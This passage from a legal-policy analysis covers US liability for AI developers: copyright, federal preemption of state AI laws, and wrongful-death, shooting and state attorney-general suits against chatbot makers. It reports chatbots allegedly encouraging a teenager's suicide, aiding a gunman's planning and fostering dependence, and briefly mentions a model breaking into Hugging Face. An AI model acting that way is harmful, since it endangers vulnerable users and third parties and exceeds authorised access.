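Spending more on care, x, does not change C, so C does not affect the level of care that minimises the total. The $2 million safeguard in the earlier example saves the company the same amount whether C is zero or $32 billion. A win for OpenAI would therefore not directly make any safeguard less worthwhile.

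The formula assumes, though, that a company can always find the money for a precaution that pays for itself, and a company short of cash may be unable to. Copyright damages reduce the profits that fund safety spending and, unlike accident liability, don't reward that spending. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore leave more money for safety, although OpenAI could just as well spend it on computing power.

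The suits could more plausibly affect safety through developers' data practices. A developer that must license or lawfully buy its training material has to know what the material is, and a list of sources would also help an auditor looking for private records or instructions for weapons. A broad fair use ruling would remove one reason to keep such a list. The effect is probably small, because licences cover so little of the data and a regulator could demand the records directly. Copyright claims over outputs would also survive the ruling, and they give developers a reason to build filters that stop a model from repeating memorised text, including personal details.

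### National importance in an injury suit

The argument that AI is too important to burden isn't limited to copyright. The department had already used a version of it in Southaven, and the department can also file statements in state courts. It is unclear how well the argument would work in an injury suit.

The argument from national importance is legally relevant in the OpenAI cases. Fair use is a question of federal law, on which federal courts have the last word, and judges can consider public benefits under the fourth factor. The national stakes are also fairly concrete, because the Times asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models trained on its work. Injury claims are different, because even federal judges must usually apply state law to them. National importance is not a defence to negligence. Judges and juries do weigh a product's usefulness when deciding whether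 its design was defective, but they weigh it against a particular alternative. If the missing safeguard was a check that interrupts conversations about suicide, the military value of the underlying model is barely relevant.

The argument would carry more weight where judges decide whether a company owed a duty of care, because they openly consider policy in that decision. During the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant fell on his building's dark stairs and later sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the company owed him no duty, because his landlord was its customer for the stairs and the judges feared crushing liability for an essential utility. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users could ask for a similar limit on claims by people who never used its product, and a government brief about national security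 would support the request. But the state's judges would decide whether to grant it, and Consolidated Edison was still liable to its own customers.

The government needs federal law to override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from the President could not by itself make state courts set aside their own rules. The closest thing to a national security exception is the government contractor defence. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Court barred state design claims where the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about. This defence might protect a model built to Pentagon specifications, but a chatbot designed for the public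 would not qualify just because soldiers also use it.

In the copyright case, the department did not argue that the government had authorised OpenAI's copying, and the omission seems deliberate. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, copyright owners whose work a contractor copies for the government, with its authorisation, must sue the United States instead of the contractor. Had that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have escaped the claim, but the Treasury would have had to pay.

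The argument would probably transfer best to remedies. The department told Stein that any relief should go no further than the plaintiffs need. A judge reviewing a large punitive award or a request to take a product offline has some discretion, and could consider national importance in using it. A state judge who cut a punitive award to protect an important company would lower D for the next developer too, without any change in the law.

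## Colorado's AI law and federal proposals to override state law

An injured person who sues an AI developer usually relies on state law, and since December 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to limit what states may do about AI. On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most "onerous" of those laws. It also told the President's advisers to write a bill for Congress that would override many state AI laws.

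A president cannot displace state law with an order, so the administration needed Congress or the courts. The task force that the Justice Department announced on January 9, 2026, was meant to use the courts, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the task force's primary mandate as challenging state AI laws. The order suggested arguing that such laws burden interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt them. Neither argument looked strong. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress had also passed no general AI statute that a state law could conflict with.

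The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline and had still published no list when the Justice Department chose Colorado's AI law as its first target in April. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's was the only state AI law that the order singled out. The order accused it of forcing models to "produce false results".

### xAI v. Weiser

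Colorado passed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers, and the companies that use their systems ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". That included disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a hiring model trained on a company's past hires might reject more women even if it isn't given the applicants' sex. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's effects.

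Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. A rejected applicant could sue under older discrimination statutes but not under this one. The case that followed therefore concerned a duty of care owed to the state, not shielding a company from private lawsuits.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, and made six constitutional claims. Its main theme was free speech. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the law an effort to build the state's preferred views "into the very fabric of AI systems". It also argued that the law was too vague, regulated commerce outside Colorado, and denied people equal protection.

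The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 on the side of the company that had sued, but only on the equal-protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to enter an equal-protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government in the same day. In Southaven, by contrast, the government tried to use its place in the suit to end it.

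*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the Justice Department's two arguments against the law. The department argues first that disparate-impact liability compels discrimination, because a company that fears a penalty will adjust its system until the numbers for each group match. It wrote in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It also argues that the law authorises discrimination, because it exempted systems meant only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

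The exemption is probably easier to challenge because it treated discrimination differently depending on its purpose, but a judge could strike it and leave the rest of the law standing. The first argument would have a much broader effect. Federal law has made employers liable for disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and a court that accepted the department's reasoning would have to explain why that older rule doesn't push employers toward the same numerical results. Colorado could also reply that it required only reasonable care, not equal outcomes.

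Neither argument would help a developer facing an ordinary injury suit, because a claim over a death or a hacked bank account does not depend on anyone's race or sex. xAI's free-speech claim, which the department didn't adopt, might help. If a model's answers are the developer's protected speech, damages for a harmful answer burden that speech, and a court would have to consider whether the First Amendment allows them.

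### The pause and the rewrite

No judge has ruled on these claims. On the day the government joined, xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion to suspend the case. The government then filed its own version, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted on April 27. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not start enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

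The pause also covers "any legislation replacing or amending" the law in the same legislative session. State lawmakers introduced such a bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It repealed the 2024 law before that law took effect.

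The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. From January 1, 2027, developers must instead give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general enforces these rules, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

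The rewrite may be the stronger law for private lawsuits. It creates no new right to sue, but it settles how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues under existing discrimination law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these systems. In the earlier formula, such a clause shifts D from the company that caused the harm to one that may have had no control over it. Voiding the clause restores the incentive for the company that makes the decisions.

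### How much the intervention caused

Most of the evidence points to causes of the repeal that came before the Justice Department's involvement, although the new bill appeared a week after the government joined the suit. Polis and Weiser had both expressed doubts about the 2024 law and had warned about a patchwork of state rules. Legislators had been trying to revise it since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and had postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. The parties also referred to replacement legislation in the terms of the pause on April 24, before anyone had introduced the bill, so they evidently expected one.

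The federal campaign as a whole probably added pressure. Goodwin lists the administration's efforts against state AI laws among the concerns that led to the committee. The intervention also made it harder to defend a law that the state's governor disliked.

It is harder to tell how much the government's involvement helped xAI get the pause. xAI has challenged two other state laws, and both times a judge refused it a preliminary injunction. Those laws were California's on disclosing training data and Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the Minnesota case as a private challenge, and the judge there faulted xAI mainly for waiting three months to sue. In Colorado, where the government joined the case, xAI got its pause without having to persuade a judge. But its opponent there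 was also willing to wait, which looks like the bigger difference.

The suit remains open, but as of mid-November the only docket entry since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Colorado took comments on its draft rules until October 26 and must adopt final ones by January 1, 2027, which would start the deadline running for xAI's motion. Under the order's wording, the new law will then begin with enforcement suspended, though it isn't entirely clear for whom. The order names no company that it protects. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported a general pause, while Cooper and colleagues described a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. Weiser's successor, who takes office in January, will inherit that question. The Justice Department will probably have to amend its complaint, since the duty it attacked no longer exists.

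The 2024 law never applied to anyone, so it has no safety record. In the same session, Colorado passed a law that deals much more directly with physical safety. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes House Bill 26-1263, which from January 2027 requires chatbot operators to have protocols for suicide and self-harm, estimate users' ages, and protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence. The federal suit did not stop Colorado from adding those duties. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still centred on the law Colorado had already repealed.

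### Which federal proposals would bar state injury claims

Congress could override state AI laws with a single statute, which the task force could not do in years of suing states one at a time. Several federal proposals would limit state AI laws, but they differ greatly in how they would affect people who have been hurt.

| Text | Could an injured person still sue under state law? | What it would add |
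|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (2025) | Not against a qualifying developer, if a professional's use of its AI led to the error | Published documentation |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Yes | A federal product liability claim |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Mostly, but perhaps not if a third party misused the model | No new general claim |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Yes | Safety frameworks, audits and fines |
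| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Unknown, as no text was public | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | Yes | Easier suits by third parties |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Yes, as neither overrides stronger state law | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, as it does not override stronger state law | Developer liability for a model's unintended acts |

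Of the proposals listed, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, most clearly protects AI developers from lawsuits. It would cover cases where a "learned professional" such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using a developer's AI. The bill's text on Congress.wiki expressly preempts state claims over "an error arising from the use of an artificial intelligence product" in professional work, if the developer qualifies for immunity. It would still allow claims of "fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside the scope of professional use". According to PYMNTS, a developer must publish a model card (a summary of how a model works and where it fails) and its main design specifications to qualify.

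A patient harmed by a bad diagnosis could still sue the doctor. The theory is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can catch its mistakes, and that the doctor's own liability gives a reason to choose tools carefully. That works if the documentation lets doctors tell a safe product from a dangerous one. If it doesn't, the doctor alone pays for flaws in the model but cannot fix them, and the developer's q falls to nearly zero for that class of errors.

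The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, goes in the opposite direction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would make developers liable under federal law for defective design, failure to warn, and other standard product claims. Injured people could sue, as could federal and state attorneys general. The act would displace state law only where the two conflict. Its main practical effect would be to settle whether AI software is a "product", which developers can still dispute.

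The effect of the White House's March 2026 legislative framework on lawsuits is less clear. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to leave general laws in place, such as those against fraud. Ordinary negligence suits would seem to survive. But the framework also asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their model to break the law, and its effect on victims would depend on how Congress defined "penalise". If the word covers only fines and prosecutions, victims could still sue. If it also covers damages, a pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice could not sue the company whose model cloned it, even if a cheap check would have prevented the fraud.

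Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, section 121 would bar state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would expressly preserve "laws of general applicability" and "common law remedies", along with state rules on how people use or deploy AI. Common law is made by judges case by case and includes most negligence law. States would also keep their product liability statutes, since these apply to every manufacturer.

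The draft would therefore protect victims' existing claims better than new state laws that make suits easier. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a model state bill in July that would declare the most advanced models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. A developer sued under such a law could argue that the law is not general, because it mentions AI models, and not common law, because a legislature wrote it. It is unclear whether the law would count as regulating "development".

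The draft also contains a smaller liability shield, for auditors. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". Without immunity, an auditor could face damages far beyond its means after one disaster, and perhaps no one would take the job. But an immune auditor that passes a careless developer could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages. The developer would stay liable, and in most states a clean audit would be evidence of care but not conclusive proof.

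The Senate negotiators' draft is the proposal most worth checking for a hidden bar on lawsuits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. They had published no text as of mid-September. A federal duty of care can help plaintiffs, who can point to a breach as proof of negligence, but it can also hurt them if Congress makes it the only duty a developer owes.

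Other drafts would widen liability. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, describes a Senate proposal that would let people sue developers for negligence and under strict liability. Plaintiffs would not have to show that a safer design existed if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Proving this is expensive when only the developer understands the system. The proposal would also void unreasonable contract limits on liability and make developer and deployer jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full award from whichever could pay.

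Trahan's own CLAIM Act, released on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A court following New York's blackout decision might turn these people away because they were never the developer's customers. A week earlier, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their AI agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

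*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes the three most recent proposals. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

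### The argument over one national rule

The case for a single rule is easiest to see in Colorado's and California's laws on automated decisions, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them. California's rules apply when software makes a decision without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's law also covers software that merely guides or assists a decision, and it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. A small company that screens job applicants could therefore have no duties under California's rules but have to write notices, keep records for three years and arrange human reviews in Colorado.

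Costs like these weigh most on small companies, which have few customers to spread them over. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no estimate of the cost and should give businesses at least twelve months after the final rules. The state answered earlier complaints by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise does not bind a later attorney general.

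This is a good argument against conflicting paperwork, but the June draft would not fix the conflict, because it leaves laws on AI use to the states. It is a weak argument against injury claims. Car makers and drug makers have long sold the same product under fifty versions of tort law, and the duty to take reasonable care varies less from state to state than disclosure forms do. States could also spare small developers without preemption by using the June draft's cutoff, which limits its safety frameworks and audits to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A cutoff would not protect a small company from a large verdict, though, and preemption's defenders have a point that a single award could close a start-up that had taken reasonable care but lost in court.

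Opponents of preemption point to Congress's record. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the proposal a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a ceiling. He argued that state lawmakers had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that states had already done more for children and consumers than the draft would. Colorado's experience gives both sides some support. The state replaced its own unpopular law without any federal ruling, but it did so before the law took effect, so other states have no results to learn from.

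The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk starts at death or injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property damage, so a single death after a conversation with a chatbot falls far below the threshold. If a future bill kept that definition but dropped the clause preserving common law remedies, no federal remedy would replace the claims that victims lost.

### Shields the administration has not backed

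The administration has not supported every protection AI companies have wanted. It rejected their request for an exemption from antitrust law, which would have shielded cooperation between them from competition suits. The June draft would renew an older and much narrower exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules.

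If existing law is to do this, it will mostly be through state tort law, which gives the administration a reason to leave common law claims alone. But it is unclear how far existing law reaches. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it was "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. The March framework would settle part of that question in developers' favour, for cases where a user misuses a model. Bessent's position is consistent with the framework only if Congress reads the framework narrowly.

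### The new Congress

Any of these bills not enacted by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, so Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. The Commerce Committee's top Democrat, who is in line to lead it, published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks on the day the CLAIM Act came out, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

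Preemption with little in return is now unlikely. Trahan accepted a three-year bar on state laws in June but had dropped it by December, after groups such as Carson's campaigned against it in her home state. But Democrats will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. A plausible bargain would therefore give Republicans and the industry one national rule for developing models, and give Democrats audits and a regulator with real powers. Negotiators would then have to decide whether to keep a clause like section 121's protection for common law remedies, and companies would have good reason to ask for its removal in the last days of talks.

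The executive order does not need a vote in Congress, so the task force can keep suing states under it. xAI's motion in Colorado could bring the equal-protection claim before a judge in early 2027.

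## Injury suits against AI developers

Damages in injury suits could make AI systems safer, because what a developer owes depends on the safeguards it built or left out. The first suit over a physical injury attributed to a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Many more have followed, most of them against OpenAI. None appears to have reached a jury, so the evidence of their effect so far consists of early rulings, settlements and any changes the companies made during the suits.

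### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III used Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented characters. His chatbot was modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Its messages declared love for him and asked him to stay faithful. In their last exchange he asked what would happen if he came home right then, and it replied "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

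On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) goes through the ruling claim by claim.

On defective design, Conway held that the app counts as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from flaws in the app itself rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would presumably be a flaw in the app, and a cruel sentence an idea or expression within it. On failure to warn, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. On negligence, Conway reasoned that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She didn't require them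 to have foreseen the particular messages, which partly answers the worry about foreseeability in *Acting with AI*.

Garcia also claimed negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. She cited a Florida law against sexual communication with children. Her deceptive-practices claim also survived, because the app offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist" and some that insisted they were real people. Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted distress on Garcia, because their conduct was aimed at her son.

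Conway's decision to let Garcia pursue Google may matter most for incentives. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety procedures, and that Google later hired them back, leaving "a shell of a company". If only the shell could owe damages, D in the earlier formula could never exceed what the shell owned. Conway allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component, because its technology went into the app, and as a party that had knowingly helped the company.

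Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on January 7, 2026, the parties settled, as did families with similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms are largely secret, but Rinkerman reports that the companies promised new safety features for users under 18. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

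### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help write his suicide note. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly replied, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival."

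The Raines' main design claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California accepts this as a test for a defect, and plaintiffs who use it don't have to prove that a safer design existed. But the test applies in strict product liability, and courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product. If ChatGPT is a service, the Raines would have to prove negligence by showing what a careful company would have done.

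OpenAI's defence is mostly about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its filing as saying that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI points out that he had told the chatbot of having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. The first point does not defeat the claim on its own, because California asks whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death, and a victim's existing illness does not rule that out.

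The hundred referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. The parties will have to argue over further safeguards, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, and what they would have cost.

The Raines' case has moved slowly. A San Francisco judge combined it with a dozen or so others around the end of January 2026, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he froze them all until a trial judge took over. Coordination should save money later, because the plaintiffs can share the work of obtaining documents from OpenAI. But MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the trial judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, a year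 after the Raines sued. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of these complaints, from ChatGPT in February, so a verdict will concern a product that most users can no longer reach.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the lawyers' request to combine the cases. The request discussed eight of the 12, including five wrongful death claims, which let a family or estate sue over a death if they can prove an underlying wrong such as negligence. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so parental controls could have protected at most two of them.

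Outside that group, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after talking to ChatGPT, so it will run alongside the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

### The Florida State University shooting and the duty to warn

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, talked to ChatGPT over several months, and that it identified his guns from photographs, explained how to use them and told him when the campus would be busiest. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a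 person likely to misuse it. She also says ChatGPT lacked a way to let someone know that police may need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* reports OpenAI's public response that ChatGPT gave factual replies with information anyone could find online and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that many of the questions showed no obvious murderous intent. Joshi responds that the conversations taken together would have led "any thinking human" to see a plan to hurt people.

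Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues in court that it could not have known about the planned attack and had no duty to alert anyone. The general rule favours OpenAI, because American law rarely requires anyone to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

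OpenAI addressed that exception on December 7, 2026, when it asked federal courts to dismiss the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter killed eight people that February. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it does not owe a "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" would. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

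A duty to alert police would be hard to design well. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would produce 495 correct alerts and about 500,000 false ones. Human reviewers could cut the false alerts but would reduce users' privacy. If the duty begins only when employees know about a threat, it also gives companies a reason to review fewer conversations, because they would then have fewer duties and a lower q without making their products safer. Ramakrishnan's concern about companies that avoid investigating their own risks applies here almost exactly.

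But Joshi and the Tumbler Ridge families also allege that the product itself helped, not only that OpenAI stayed silent. This claim is closer to Conway's reasoning in *Garcia*, where the duty came from putting a risky product on the market, and it doesn't depend on treating OpenAI as a therapist. Joshi's difficulty is that a man's deliberate crime came between the product and her husband's death.

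### The First Amendment defence

OpenAI's other defence in the Florida State case is free speech, which Character.AI had tried first. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every private tort claim against it.

The defence has a serious basis. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have treated a damages award as a restriction on speech much like a fine. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, then Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the test for incitement. That test requires speech that is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Nobody at OpenAI intended anything about Ikner, so the plaintiffs would almost certainly lose under it.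 (Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, is a separate defence.)

Conway let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" so early in the case. Several free-speech advocates think she got this wrong. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises her for describing chatbot output as words "strung together", and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the attempt to appeal. The argument from users' rights seems strong whatever the status of the model. People read chatbot answers to learn things, and the government could not ban answers about politics merely because software wrote them.

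Even so, a free-speech defense doesn't defeat every injury claim, and courts reached different results in two older cases. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a published guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers over three murders. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

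OpenAI will say that ChatGPT is like the mushroom guide. Joshi can answer that a book gives every reader the same text, whereas ChatGPT had one man's whole history of questions when it replied to him. She has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's motion still appears to be pending.

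Much depends on how judges apply Conway's line between the app and its content. A court can require age checks, alerts to a relative and limits on session length without objecting to anything a chatbot wrote. If judges accept the line, the First Amendment would reduce q sharply for claims about what a chatbot wrote but much less for claims about missing features. Miller (2026) points out in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the Tumbler Ridge suits could settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech at all.

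### Suits by state attorneys general

Families have to prove that a chatbot helped cause a particular death. States can avoid having to prove this by suing over what a company told its customers.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence, design defect and public nuisance, but the first four rest on its statute against unfair and deceptive practices. At the start of the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The state is also running a criminal investigation over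 the university shooting.

OpenAI moved the civil case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because Florida had mentioned the federal children's privacy statute. A judge sent it back in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports her view that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under this rare doctrine, a federal law displaces a field of state law so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court.

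On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to the collection of children's data and to flattering, human-sounding replies that they say build dependence. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a July incident in which its model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is unusual among these claims because it covers a developer's conduct before a product hurts any customer.

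These suits raise q in the formula. A state has its own lawyers, doesn't need a share of the winnings, and can win on deception without showing that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicide. Penalties can also be large without proof that a child died. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could cost up to $1 billion.

The weakness of deception law as a safety incentive is that a company that overstates its safety can fix the problem by toning down its advertising, which is cheaper than making the product safer. Changing the advertising doesn't fix negligence or a defective design, which is a reason for states to keep those counts in their suits.

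### The nonprofits' suit to freeze new models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI might someday destroy humanity.

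These suits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The law doesn't provide damages, so a court order is the only threat the companies face under it. An order is arguably better than damages for a harm too large for any company to pay for, because damages after a catastrophe would come too late.

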